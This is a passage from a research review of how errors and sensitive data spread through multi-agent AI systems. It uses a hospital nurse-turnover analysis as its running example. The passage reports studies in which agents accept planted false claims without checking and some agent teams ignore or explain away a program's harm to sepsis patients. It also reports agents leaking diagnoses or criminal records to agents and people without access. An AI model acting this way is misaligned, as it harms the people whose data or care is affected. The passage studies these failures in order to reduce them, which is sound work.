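Removing RADAR's initial evidence increased silent errors more than removing its checks did. Without that evidence, RADAR was no better than DS-STAR at avoiding them. This is awkward for an organisation that wants to hide confidential records from the models, as the Schleswig-Holstein police search tool does. In that test, the agent began with only a description of the files but could still open them later, so hiding them throughout might cause even more silent errors.

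On KramaBench, experts who did the tasks themselves scored 0.768, compared with 0.723 for RADAR on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.738 on GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.460 on the older GPT-4.1-mini. The overall gap between the experts and RADAR with the two newer models is small, but it varies widely by subject. In biomedicine, the subject closest to the hospital's data, the experts scored 1.000 and RADAR scored 0.667 with either newer model. On wildfire data, RADAR scored higher than the experts with both models. Each subject has few tasks, so these differences are uncertain. The experts were also solving problems from scratch, which is a different job from finding the mistake in someone else's finished report.

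### Causes of failure under strict marking

In *DataSpace*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) traced failures to their causes one task at a time. Their benchmark has 410 tasks in finance, economics and healthcare. In each task, the agent receives a question and a folder, typically with about 20 files, and must return a complete table. Grok 4.5 got 66.34 per cent of the tasks right, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.63 per cent and Kimi K3 53.41 per cent. Three other models scored below 40 per cent, including Claude Sonnet 5 at 32.93 per cent.

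GPT-5.6 Sol then proposed a main cause for each of 136 failures by Grok 4.5. A human researcher checked the evidence and confirmed or changed each proposed cause.

| Where Grok 4.5 went wrong | Failures |
| --- | --- |
| Writing out the answer after finding the right values | 71 |
| Misunderstanding the task | 31 |
| Giving a field, record or value the wrong meaning | 12 |
| Reading the contents of the right file | 9 |
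| Calculating | 5 |
| Running out of steps or failing to submit | 5 |
| Choosing the wrong source | 3 |

Of the 71 failures in writing out the answer, 60 were tables with too many or too few columns. The marking program compares whole tables, so one extra column makes a correct answer fail. A hospital manager would hardly mind an extra column and would probably notice a missing one. The worrying failures were less common. Grok 4.5 misunderstood a condition, a period or the population in question in 13 cases, and gave a field the wrong meaning in five, the same kind of error as the hospital's payroll error.

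Only three failures came from choosing the wrong source, which seems to contradict the finding that wrong scope or selection is the most common error. Much of the difference comes from how the errors are categorised. Li and colleagues class a misunderstood population as misunderstanding the task, whereas RADAR's category of scope or selection could well include it. In DAComp, faults in execution and calculation made up 59 per cent of failures on average. These shares depend heavily on the tasks, the models and the marking, and none of them predicts which errors would be most common at a hospital.

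All six models did worse on tasks that required joining tables, by between 9.7 and 19.8 percentage points. Those tasks may also be harder in other ways, but the result is relevant to the nurse question, which requires joining payroll to sickness records.

### When a second look finds the same false figure

In the tests so far, the agents had access to sound data and misused it. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested whether agents notice when a tool returns a wrong figure. They placed software between the agent and its tools to alter a result while leaving the source tables unchanged. In one example, Store B has the highest revenue, $450,000, but the altered result attributes this amount to Store A. The amount is plausible, so the agent can discover the error only by checking the source table.

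With unaltered results, a GPT model running in three agent frameworks answered 92 to 99 per cent of 118 tasks correctly. Altering the results lowered these scores by 26 to 39 percentage points. Tao and Yin also compared three models on 34 numerical tasks. In LangGraph, one of the frameworks, all three scored 100 per cent with unaltered results. With altered results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 68 per cent, Qwen3.6-35B 38 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini 32 per cent. In 79 per cent of the runs in which GPT-5.4-mini received a false answer, it adopted that answer without checking it or commenting on it.

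An obvious remedy is to tell the agent to verify its work. Tao and Yin compared several ways of doing this with Claude Haiku 4.5, again on the 118 tasks with altered results:

| Method | Correct answers (%) |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt | 89 |
| A fresh second attempt, with no instruction to verify | 100 |
| A second attempt that receives the first answer and an instruction to check it | 90 |
| The same, with a general checklist | 97 |

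The instruction to verify did no better than trying again. It may not have done worse, because the automatic marking missed some correct answers. When people marked a sample of 20 tasks, they gave both approaches full marks.

The evidence available at the second look mattered much more. In the main test, the software altered only one result per task, so a second attempt could find correct data. In a separate experiment on 24 tasks with public data, Tao and Yin controlled what the agent saw the second time. With clean evidence, fresh attempts succeeded 48 times out of 48 and reviews of the first attempt 47 times. When every relevant value was false, neither method ever succeeded.

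The hospital's critic would be in this last position if it reran the query on the "end of post" field. It is unknown how much a separate source, such as the personnel department's headcount, would help, because every check in the main tasks relied on the same source tables as the original answer. The tables also had no more than a dozen rows. Tao and Yin planted the errors themselves, so their results show how agents respond to a false figure but not how often real tools produce one.

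### How much "no errors found" is worth

Agents also check their own work for mistakes. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how well they do this. The tasks come from TerminalBench 2.1 and involve working at a computer's command line, for example to complete a program or set up a service, rather than analysing data.

Ten models attempted 89 tasks three times each. Three language models read the records of these runs and located the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. Luo and colleagues then recreated the computer's state at that point and ran the official test on it. This allowed them to compare the outcome of the agent's first round of checks with the truth. The averages across the ten models were:

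- Agents checked 99.53 per cent of their complete solutions.
- When a check indicated an error, the solution really was wrong 92.65 per cent of the time.
- The checks detected 61.43 per cent of wrong solutions.
- Agents went on to repair 49.36 per cent of the errors they had detected.
- When the checks found no error, the solution was right only 51.52 per cent of the time.

The last figure follows from the others. Only about 32 in every 100 first solutions were right, and the checks passed roughly 90 per cent of those, or 29. They also passed about 26 of the 68 wrong ones. So the checks found no error in about 55 solutions, and a little over half of those were right.

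The chance that a solution is right when it passes the check therefore depends on how often the agent's first solutions are right. If 80 in every 100 first solutions were right and the checks were no better, about 90 per cent of the solutions that passed would be right. A hospital that doesn't know how often its analyst agent is right can't tell how far to trust a pass from the critic. A warning is easier to interpret, and the personnel analyst should nearly always follow it up.

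The models differed in ways that the averages do not show. GPT-5.5 detected 49.60 per cent of its wrong solutions and repaired 75.46 per cent of the errors it detected. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B detected more of its wrong solutions (69.75 per cent) but repaired only 23.65 per cent of those it detected. This may be because stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, and the mistakes that remain are harder to find. If so, a better model would give the hospital fewer wrong reports, but its critic might miss a larger share of them.

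Checking and reworking were still worthwhile, as average accuracy rose from 32 per cent at the first complete solution to 57 per cent at the end of the run.

This kind of checking may work less well for data analysis than for mathematical proofs. In an example that Luo and colleagues reproduce, a proof-checking program rejected an agent's completed proof and pointed to the faulty line, and the proof passed once the agent repaired that line. No program will reject a data analysis in this way because it defines a leaver wrongly.

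### Questions without an answer key

A benchmark needs right answers to mark against, so its makers tend to remove ambiguous questions. Tao and Yin dropped two because "conversion rate" could be based on clicks or on the number of times an advertisement was shown, and the choice changed which sales channel ranked first. In DataSpace, two experts worked on each task independently, repaired the tasks they disagreed on, and discarded those they couldn't settle. DAComp's marking schemes are more flexible and accept several methods, but experts still decided beforehand what a good analysis would contain.

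Organisations often ask ambiguous questions, as the hospital did, so silent errors from misreading a question may be more common in practice than in these benchmarks.

The hospital could write its own small answer key by having a payroll clerk work out last year's turnover by hand for five wards, including one that changed its name and one with many internal transfers. The agents would then answer the same question whenever the hospital changed a model or an instruction. Five wards would be too few to give a reliable error rate, but enough to reveal the confusion between "end of post" and "end of employment".

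These tests also leave out human review. People wrote tasks, marked answers and, for KramaBench, did the work themselves, but nobody checked an agent's result before it counted as final. Nobody knows how many of RADAR's 289 silent errors a reviewer would have stopped. RADAR keeps a record of every operation, which a reviewer could read, but Yan and colleagues measured only how the system affected the agents' results.

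## Models and experiments on how errors pass between agents

Benchmarks count how many of a system's final results are wrong. Researchers try to find where someone could have stopped an error by scoring each agent's output in turn, or by planting an error at one point and following it through the system.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose each of the hospital's five agents does its part correctly 95 per cent of the time, and a mistake by any of them spoils the report. Suppose also that the mistakes are independent, so one agent's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that the report is right is then

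0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

About 23 reports in 100 are wrong. If a final reviewer catches 70 per cent of those, the hospital still releases about 7 wrong reports for every 100 the agents write. Better agents would help more than a better reviewer here. Raising the agents' accuracy to 99 per cent would cut the 7 to about 1.5, while raising the reviewer's catch rate to 90 per cent would cut it to about 2.3.

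Real agents' mistakes are not independent, which changes the two results in opposite directions. If the agents tend to fail on the same difficult questions, their mistakes are concentrated in fewer reports, and more than 77 per cent of reports are right. In the extreme case, all five agents fail on the same 5 questions in 100, and the other 95 reports are right. But the same tendency makes a checking agent less useful, because it is most likely to fail on the reports that contain mistakes.

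### Why agents fail together

Suppose the analyst produces 100 wrong tables. A critic that catches 70 per cent of errors, whatever their cause, lets 30 through. Now suppose the critic runs on the same model as the analyst, and 20 of the tables are wrong because of a mistake about payroll data that the model makes in both roles. The critic passes all 20, plus 24 of the other 80 (30 per cent), for a total of 44. A second critic on the same model would catch most of the 24 but none of the 20.

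Agreement between such agents is therefore weak evidence that they are right, as with the two assessors in the diabetes study by Del Castillo Suero and colleagues. Running the critic on a different model may stop it from missing the same errors as the other agents, but this doesn't help if the critic is given a wrong definition of a leaver and checks the work against it. Only evidence from outside the chain, such as the personnel department's headcount, can expose a wrong premise.

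Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, name six ways in which agents that are safe on their own can fail together. They work at the Gradient Institute in Australia and consider systems in which one organisation controls all the agents, as the hospital does. They leave the remedies to each organisation. At the hospital, the causes and some matching controls might look like this:

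| Cause | How it could arise | Possible control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cascading reliability failures | The retriever picks the wrong payroll field and every later agent builds on it | Compare the number of leavers with an outside count before the analysis starts |
| Communication failures | A note that payroll codes changed in April never reaches the analyst | Pass on the original note as well as a summary |
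| Monoculture collapse (similar models fail on the same inputs) | The analyst and the critic both misread "end of post" | Run the critic on a different model |
| Conformity bias (agents reinforce each other's errors) | The critic sees the analyst's figure and goes along with it | Have the critic calculate the figure before it sees the analyst's |
| Wrong assumptions about other agents | The planner expects the retriever to define a leaver, and the retriever expects the planner to | Require a written definition at the handoff |
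| Mixed motives | The designer rewards the retriever for speed, so it skips slow sources | Judge every agent by the final report |

There is little evidence that mixing models helps. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 13 mixed teams on a web research benchmark. With a central orchestrator, the mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams whose agents worked as peers, without an orchestrator, gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. These scores measure overall success, so they don't show whether a critic running on a different model catches different errors. But they suggest that the hospital shouldn't accept a much weaker critic for the sake of variety.

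### What later agents do with a false claim

The chain arithmetic assumes that no agent corrects an earlier mistake. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents do. The experiment used 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics ranging from DNA to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own.

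The researchers split every answer into single factual claims. They scored each claim between 0 (well supported) and 1 (unsupported), using a list of reference facts and a language model as judge. An answer's hallucination score, h, is the average over its claims. The amplification factor compares the last answer with the first:

A = h_last / h_first

A value of A below 1 means that the errors shrank. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, so A was 0.64. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345, so A was 0.84. Agents corrected 35 per cent of the claims that the researchers traced from one agent to the next, weakened 19 per cent, repeated the error in 21 per cent, made 7 per cent worse and deleted 11 per cent.

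Factual accuracy fell slightly as well, from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains, because the agents removed or distorted some true details along with the false ones. A report can contain fewer false statements because it leaves more out. The hospital's writer might cut a doubtful sentence about night shifts and lose the warning that some nurses skipped their exit interviews.

The main result has a serious weakness because GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, so the improvement might come from the last model rather than from repeated checking. In a separate test of all six possible orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first and about 0.33 when it answered last. Seeing earlier answers therefore seems to explain a little over half of the fall in the main result, and the choice of the last model could explain the rest.

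In its simplest form, the mathematical model behind the study describes each agent's score like this:

h_i = α h_(i−1) + c

Here α is the share of the previous agent's error that survives, and c is the error that comes from the question itself, for example from ambiguity. If α is below 1, the score settles at c / (1 − α). With α = 0.5 and c = 0.1, a first score of 0.4 falls to 0.3, then 0.25, and approaches 0.2. Adding agents can't push the score below this limit, but a clearer question can, because it reduces c. For the hospital, this favours checking the planner's definition of a leaver over adding another critic. However, Jamshidi and colleagues report no estimate of α, so the equation has not yet produced a testable prediction.

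### How a false claim spreads through a network

Agents can use general knowledge to correct a false statement about DNA, but not one about a particular hospital's payroll. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to the hospital's by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the instructions of the agent that starts the work. They counted how many agents repeated the notice or relied on it. In five of six widely used frameworks, every agent ended up accepting it, including the reviewer or quality assurance agents in some of the teams.

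Their model of the spread resembles models of infectious disease. Let s_i(t) be the chance that agent i has accepted the false claim by round t. Then

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π_j (1 − β a_ij s_j(t))]

The quantities are:

- β, the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it on to a reader in one round.
- δ, the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it.
- a_ij, which is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 if it doesn't.
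- Π_j, an instruction to multiply over all the agents j.

The first term covers agents that still hold the claim, and the second covers agents that have just accepted it. If β is 0.6, an agent that receives the claim from one other agent has a 60 per cent chance of accepting it. If it receives the claim from two, the chance rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84 per cent. The higher chance would apply to the hospital's writer if both the analyst and the critic sent it the wrong number of leavers, even though the critic had only copied the number.

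When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to their experiments, β was between 0.37 and 0.92, depending on how the agents were connected. The recovery rate δ was never above 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim once they had accepted it. The curves closely follow the observations they were fitted to, but achieving this is much easier than forecasting the spread in a new system.

The model also predicts that a small error will grow when β ρ(A) > δ. Here A is the table of all the a_ij, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, which tends to be larger when more agents read one another's work. This rule can miss errors that spread through a strictly one-way chain, which matters to the hospital. In such a chain ρ(A) is zero, so the condition is never met, but an error can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues call an index based on this rule a heuristic, not a calibrated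 predictor of risk.

In two frameworks with a central orchestrator, a false claim that started at the orchestrator reached every agent, while one that started at a worker reached only 10 per cent of agents in one framework and 16 per cent in the other. In such systems, a person with time for only one check should therefore read what the orchestrator sends out.

The researchers also varied when they corrected the error. A correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and one at step 6 came after 3.9. This increase is almost automatic, since more work precedes a later correction. The result shows how much work someone would have to redo, but it doesn't show that late corrections fail.

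Errors that arrived in an ordinary message spread much less. When the researchers inserted a false claim without presenting it as an official instruction, it reached the final output in fewer than 12 per cent of runs in every setting but one, including data analysis tasks. The exception was one framework on mathematical tasks, at 47 per cent. Agents may be more willing to question messages than their instructions. But the two experiments measured different things (acceptance by agents in one and errors in the final output in the other), so the contrast is only suggestive.

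### Stopping a claim at the handoff

Xie and colleagues tested a remedy that checks the messages between agents. Software splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the software blocks the message and returns it to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence. Other claims go through with a warning label, or wait while the software checks them against an outside source. Unlike RADAR's checks, which compare an operation with the data, these compare a statement with earlier statements.

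In tests on three frameworks with inserted errors, some deliberately disguised, the final output was free of the error in 89 per cent of runs with the lightest version and 94 per cent with the strictest. The figure was 32 per cent when agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them. The strictest version used about four and a half times as many tokens per sound result as self-review, and the lightest about 1.7 times as many.

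The most useful result came from switching off parts of the strictest version. Without the step that blocks and returns a message, only 3 per cent of runs ended free of the error, compared with 2 per cent with no protection at all, even though the software was still looking for false claims. A hospital has the same problem if its critic agent writes "leaver definition uncertain" in a log while the writer agent carries on drafting, so the warning has to stop the work until someone deals with it.

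This remedy also depends on the outside source. Nothing in the record would contradict the claim that "end of post" shows when a nurse left. The strictest version would look the claim up, but it would catch the mistake only if the hospital had given it a document that explains the fields, such as a payroll manual.

### Measuring how each agent responds

The spread model uses one β for all agents, but a careful critic and a careless writer may respond very differently to the same error. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, therefore measure each agent separately. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), has four steps:

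1. Run the system twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error.
2. Have a language model score how far the two runs differ at each agent's input and output. It scores four kinds of difference from 0 to 1: false facts, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance.
3. Use many such pairs to estimate two tables of numbers for each agent v. A_v describes how the planted error and earlier agents' outputs combine in its input, and M_v describes how much of a difference in its input appears in its output.
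4. Multiply these along every route from the planted error to the final answer, and add up the routes.

For each agent the calculation is

x_in = A_v f and x_out = M_v x_in

where f lists the differences arriving from the planted error and from earlier agents.

In a simplified case, one kind of error enters the hospital's system with size 1. The retriever passes on 0.9 of it, the analyst 0.8 and the critic 0.5, while the writer passes on everything it receives. If the writer sees only the critic's version, the error in the report is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If the writer instead draws equally on the critic's version and the analyst's original table, which has an error of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the error in the report is 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.54. The critic then removes only half as much error from the report, because half of the writer's input has not passed through it.

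Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six arrangements of agents, mostly on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They compared the predicted ranking of the set-ups by vulnerability with the measured ranking. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, REPA scored between 0.83 and 0.85. A simpler method that relates the planted error directly to the final answer, without modelling the agents in between, scored between 0.36 and 0.58.

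REPA was much less good at predicting the size of the effect. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. Across ten subject areas, the match between predicted and measured order averaged 0.81 but fell to 0.50 in the worst. The measurements are also flawed because the scoring model was given information about the planted error and told to ignore it, which it may not have done. REPA can help a designer choose the less vulnerable of two arrangements, but it can't predict how many of a hospital's reports will be wrong.

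The experiments also found that an error in the material all agents share reduced accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the same error at a single agent reduced it by about 2 to 4 points. It is therefore probably more useful to check shared inputs, such as the definition of a leaver or the payroll extract, before the agents start than to check any one agent's work.

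REPA can also trace a fault back to its source by looking for an agent whose work has deteriorated by more than its inputs explain. When the researchers disabled one agent in a test, this method found the source 77 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for picking out the agents whose work had changed. In another test, restoring the one agent that REPA selected raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, almost the level of the undamaged system (0.32). A disabled agent returns a placeholder instead of an answer, so these faults were far more visible than a wrong payroll field. A reviewer who finds an odd figure in the draft can still apply the same principle. The agent to correct is the one that received sound material and passed on faulty material, which may have happened several handoffs before the figure looks strange.

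### With and without a coordinator

An orchestrator spreads its own errors, but it can also catch other agents' errors. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task set and architecture. All had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Architecture | Error amplification | Failed tasks (%) |
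| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53 |
| Agents work separately and software joins their outputs | 17.2 | 63 |
| Agents debate as equals | 7.8 | 52 |
| A central orchestrator directs the agents | 4.4 | 54 |
| An orchestrator, plus direct messages between agents | 5.1 | 55 |

The middle column is an estimate of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents generate. The figure of 17 for separate agents does not mean that they make 17 times as many mistakes. The last column counts failures, and it shows that separate agents failed only about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. The team with an orchestrator did no better than a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for other differences between the architectures, error amplification had no clear effect of its own on success.

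The systems differed more in the kinds of error they made than in their total errors. Agents working separately left out information from earlier steps at a rate of 24.1 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for teams with an orchestrator. This conflicts with Anthropic's warning that details get lost at the orchestrator, though a team with a low average rate could still lose a crucial detail. Accumulated numerical errors fell less, from between 20.9 and 24.1 per cent with a single agent to 18.3 per cent with an orchestrator.

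The benefit of a team also depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could examine regulations, company filings and operations in parallel, teams with an orchestrator scored 0.631, compared with 0.349 for single agents. On a planning game in which every step depended on the one before, every team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. The nurse question involves both kinds of work. Agents can read exit interviews and sickness records in parallel, but they cannot calculate a turnover rate until the retriever has fetched the right leavers' records.

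### When no agent is responsible for the whole

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that agents check less when they work in a team. They asked a single agent and a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The program was supposed to find at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both with this data, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

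With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs found a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17 points. Testing a model alone, or a team on a different task, would not have predicted these results.

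A language model then read the agents' records to find out what had happened. In the sepsis task, teams running on Mythos Preview were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data and less likely to notice that it would harm patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix the problem. Some agents passed the problem on, explained it away or ignored it because it lay outside their assigned part. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in psychology that people are slower to help in an emergency when others are present.

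Across all five models, the single agent led the team by 24 points, but by only 4 points when the researchers compared runs that matched on whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours statistically account for about 84 per cent of the gap. The researchers did not randomly assign teams to test or not to test, so another factor could explain both the testing and the result. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

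The table shows how the sepsis programs improved under different remedies, compared with the ordinary team.

| Change to the team | Gain in share of sepsis cases found (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 (could be chance) |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 |
| One agent in charge of safety | 26.4 |
| Safety specification and an agent in charge | 31.8 |

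The agent in charge was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file to ensure it. Combining this agent with a written specification was also the most reliable remedy on the news task. In ten consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead helped in a similar way, mainly with the older model Claude Opus 4.1. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. All the teams ran on Claude models, so other models may behave differently.

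The hospital's agents divide responsibility in much the same way as the teams in the sepsis task, although those teams made a bad choice between two stated goals rather than confusing two payroll fields. The retriever is responsible for the query, the analyst for the arithmetic and the critic for the code. None of them is responsible for checking whether 300 leavers is a believable number for this hospital.

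An agent that checks the whole analysis would need to see payroll, sickness records and interviews together, but separate access rights were the strongest reason for using several agents. The hospital could instead give the job to the personnel analyst, who may already have access to these records. It would have to be a stated duty with the power to stop the report, since a reviewer with a vague role might assume that the agents had already checked.

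### How far question-answering tests carry over

The work on the hallucination cascade and REPA relies on question-answering tests, and Kim and colleagues warn that simple question tests can give a misleading picture of agents. When several agents answer the same self-contained question, a vote can cancel out individual mistakes. In longer tasks, each agent acts on what earlier agents did, so there may be no independent answers to vote on.

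Agents probably correct errors in an organisation's own records less often than they correct errors in question-answering tests. A model may be able to correct another agent's false statement about photosynthesis because it conflicts with what the model learned in training, but it has no such knowledge to check a column of leaving dates against.

Numbers allow checks that prose does not, such as comparing totals or row counts. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams whose agents checked one another reduced factual errors most in financial analysis, by 31.4 per cent, which the researchers attribute to the task's structured numerical outputs. The experiments on how errors spread also included data analysis tasks, but the planted errors were false statements in messages rather than wrong selections hidden in a table.

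The paired runs in REPA would be easy to copy on a small scale. The personnel analyst could take last year's turnover question, whose answer is known, and run it once with the correct payroll field and once with "end of post". Comparing the two runs at each handoff would show whether any agent flags the wrong field. If none does, the hospital needs a person or an independent headcount at retrieval, before the other agents use the figures.

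## Measurements of sensitive data leaking between agents

When agents hand work to each other, they can pass on the underlying records along with any wrong figures. A final report can contain no personal details even though the system has copied a nurse's diagnosis to agents, tools and logs that didn't need it.

### One sickness record, five agents

Suppose the hospital's sickness file has a row for a nurse on Ward 7, with a staff number, the ward, the dates of a five-month absence and the diagnosis, depression. To find out whether long absences come before resignations, the agents need the staff number (to join the row to payroll), the ward and the dates, but not the diagnosis. However, the planner requests "sickness records of all nurses", and the retriever fetches whole rows.

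| Agent | What it does | What it needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | Asks for whole records, then reads a progress note that mentions the diagnosis | The names of the fields |
| Retriever | Fetches the row and sends all of it to the analyst | Staff number, ward and dates |
| Analyst | Joins the row to payroll, saves the table in shared memory and sends it to an outside charting tool | Staff number, ward and dates for the join, and only totals for the chart |
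| Critic | Receives the joined table and repeats the calculation | The table without the diagnosis |
| Writer | Opens the table in shared memory to look up the totals | The totals |

The report then states that nurses with long absences resign more often, without naming anyone. By now the diagnosis has reached all five agents, the shared memory, the charting tool and the log of every step. Deleting the row from the sickness file would not remove any of these copies.

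### What AgentLeak counted as a leak

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measures how often sensitive data leaks between agents. It uses 1,000 scenarios, 250 each in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 sensitive fields, and the task needs three of them. Two experts in each subject rated how necessary every field was, and a field counted as permitted only if both thought the task probably or definitely required it. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.75 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

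A leak occurs when, for some field v and some channel with content c,

v ∈ V, v ∉ A and sim(v, c) > 0.72

Here V is the set of sensitive fields, A is the set of permitted ones, and sim measures how closely the content matches the field's value. Software looked for planted marker words and for recognisable formats such as social security numbers, and a language model judged the rest. The model found 82 per cent of the detected leaks because agents usually paraphrase, and a search for "depression" would miss "off for five months with low mood". An expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and confirmed 94, so false alarms probably explain little of the result.

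A leak in this sense violates data minimisation, the principle of using only the data a task needs, which is also a legal duty. It differs from a breach because it can happen without any outsider seeing the data. El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that every unnecessary copy makes a later breach more likely. However, they are inconsistent about what agents may share. Their formula exempts the fields a task needs, but elsewhere they describe all the sensitive fields as unauthorised in internal messages. If they scored leaks by that stricter rule, some of the leaks they counted were data that agents had to share to do the task.

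### Where the data went

Each of five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) ran every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. This produced 4,979 usable traces, each recording both runs. The models date from 2024, so the rates are not estimates for current systems.

| Where sensitive data leaked | Share of traces (%) |
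| --- | --- |
| Final output, single agent | 43.2 |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2 |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8 |
| The two agents' shared memory | 46.7 |
| At least one of the three two-agent channels | 68.9 |
| Messages or memory, with a clean final output | 41.7 |

Using two agents reduced leakage in the final output, perhaps because the coordinator received a more structured task. The two-agent total of 68.9 per cent is higher than the single agent's 43.2 per cent, but it covers three channels instead of one.

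El Yagoubi and colleagues found a leak in 68.9 per cent of traces. In total, 41.7 per cent of traces had an internal leak but a clean output, so checking only the output misses about 61 per cent of the traces with a leak (41.7 / 68.9). El Yagoubi and colleagues understate this when they write that the check misses 41.7 per cent of violations, because that figure is a share of all traces. The problem was worst in healthcare, where 62.4 per cent of all traces had an internal leak but a clean output, compared with 24.6 per cent in corporate work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least, in 3.3 per cent of final outputs and in the messages of 28.1 per cent of traces. Mistral Large leaked most, at 47.5 and 96.2 per cent.

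Every trace with a leak in shared memory also had one in the messages or the output. An organisation that can monitor only one internal channel should therefore probably start with the messages. But the main test left out tool inputs and logs. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested these separately, with 100 scenarios per model. Agents sent unnecessary sensitive data to tools in 62 to 86 per cent of scenarios, and leaks in the logs were even more common. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 74 per cent for tools and 85 per cent for logs. The logs include the model's reasoning, which can mention data that the agent decides not to send.

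Half of AgentLeak's scenarios contained no attack, and messages leaked data in 69.3 per cent of those, about the same as in the others. AgentLeak therefore covers accidental oversharing between cooperating agents, although *Loose Lips* (2026) criticises it for measuring only whether someone can extract data. Smaller sets of attack-free scenarios gave leak rates near 30 per cent, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

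### Newer models and larger teams

In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) reran 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios with teams of up to ten agents. Their main test used the model Qwen3-32B on a local server. Between 61 and 63 per cent of scenarios had at least one unauthorised disclosure, regardless of how the agents were connected.

How the agents were connected affected who received the data. Without any attack, the data reached at least one of the added agents in 35 per cent of scenarios when one coordinator directed six workers, and in 50 per cent when seven agents formed a two-level hierarchy. The added agents were defined as having no right to the data, so a hospital that adds a critic agent and gives it proper access rights would count fewer of these disclosures as leaks.

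The choice of model affected leakage even more. Across the larger teams, data reached an added agent in 57 to 66 per cent of scenarios with GPT-5-mini, but in only 9 to 12 per cent with Gemini 3.7 Flash. In the hierarchy, Gemini passed on salaries, birth dates and similar items less than 4 per cent of the time, but it passed on internal notes 36 per cent of the time and criminal histories 64 per cent. Such a model might withhold a nurse's staff number but forward a manager's comment about why the nurse was away.

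Checking can cause leaks. When one agent asked another to confirm a particular value, the question or reply disclosed protected data in 26 per cent of turns, compared with less than 3 per cent of other turns. The hospital's critic could therefore ask whether an absence lasted more than 90 days, which it needs to know, without mentioning depression.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also tested whether someone could work out a protected value from messages that didn't disclose it, and confirmed no cases in 179,098 tests. Those tests did not include what colleagues on Ward 7 already remember, which would identify the nurse there.

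The newest models still send data to the wrong people. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents on 936 office tasks, using twelve combinations of model and agent software. In one task, a recruitment coordinator asked for an update on job candidates to send to the hiring manager. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra included a candidate's criminal record from a background check, which the manager had no right to see. The share of tasks with such a leak ranged from 32.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit. A person who checked 50 of GPT-6 Astra's runs agreed with the automatic verdict on 46.

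Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that encourage oversharing and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which did well in the larger teams, leaked in 93.7 per cent of these tasks. A hospital that chooses a model for its low leak rate in one test can't expect the same rate with its own records.

### Giving each agent only the fields it needs

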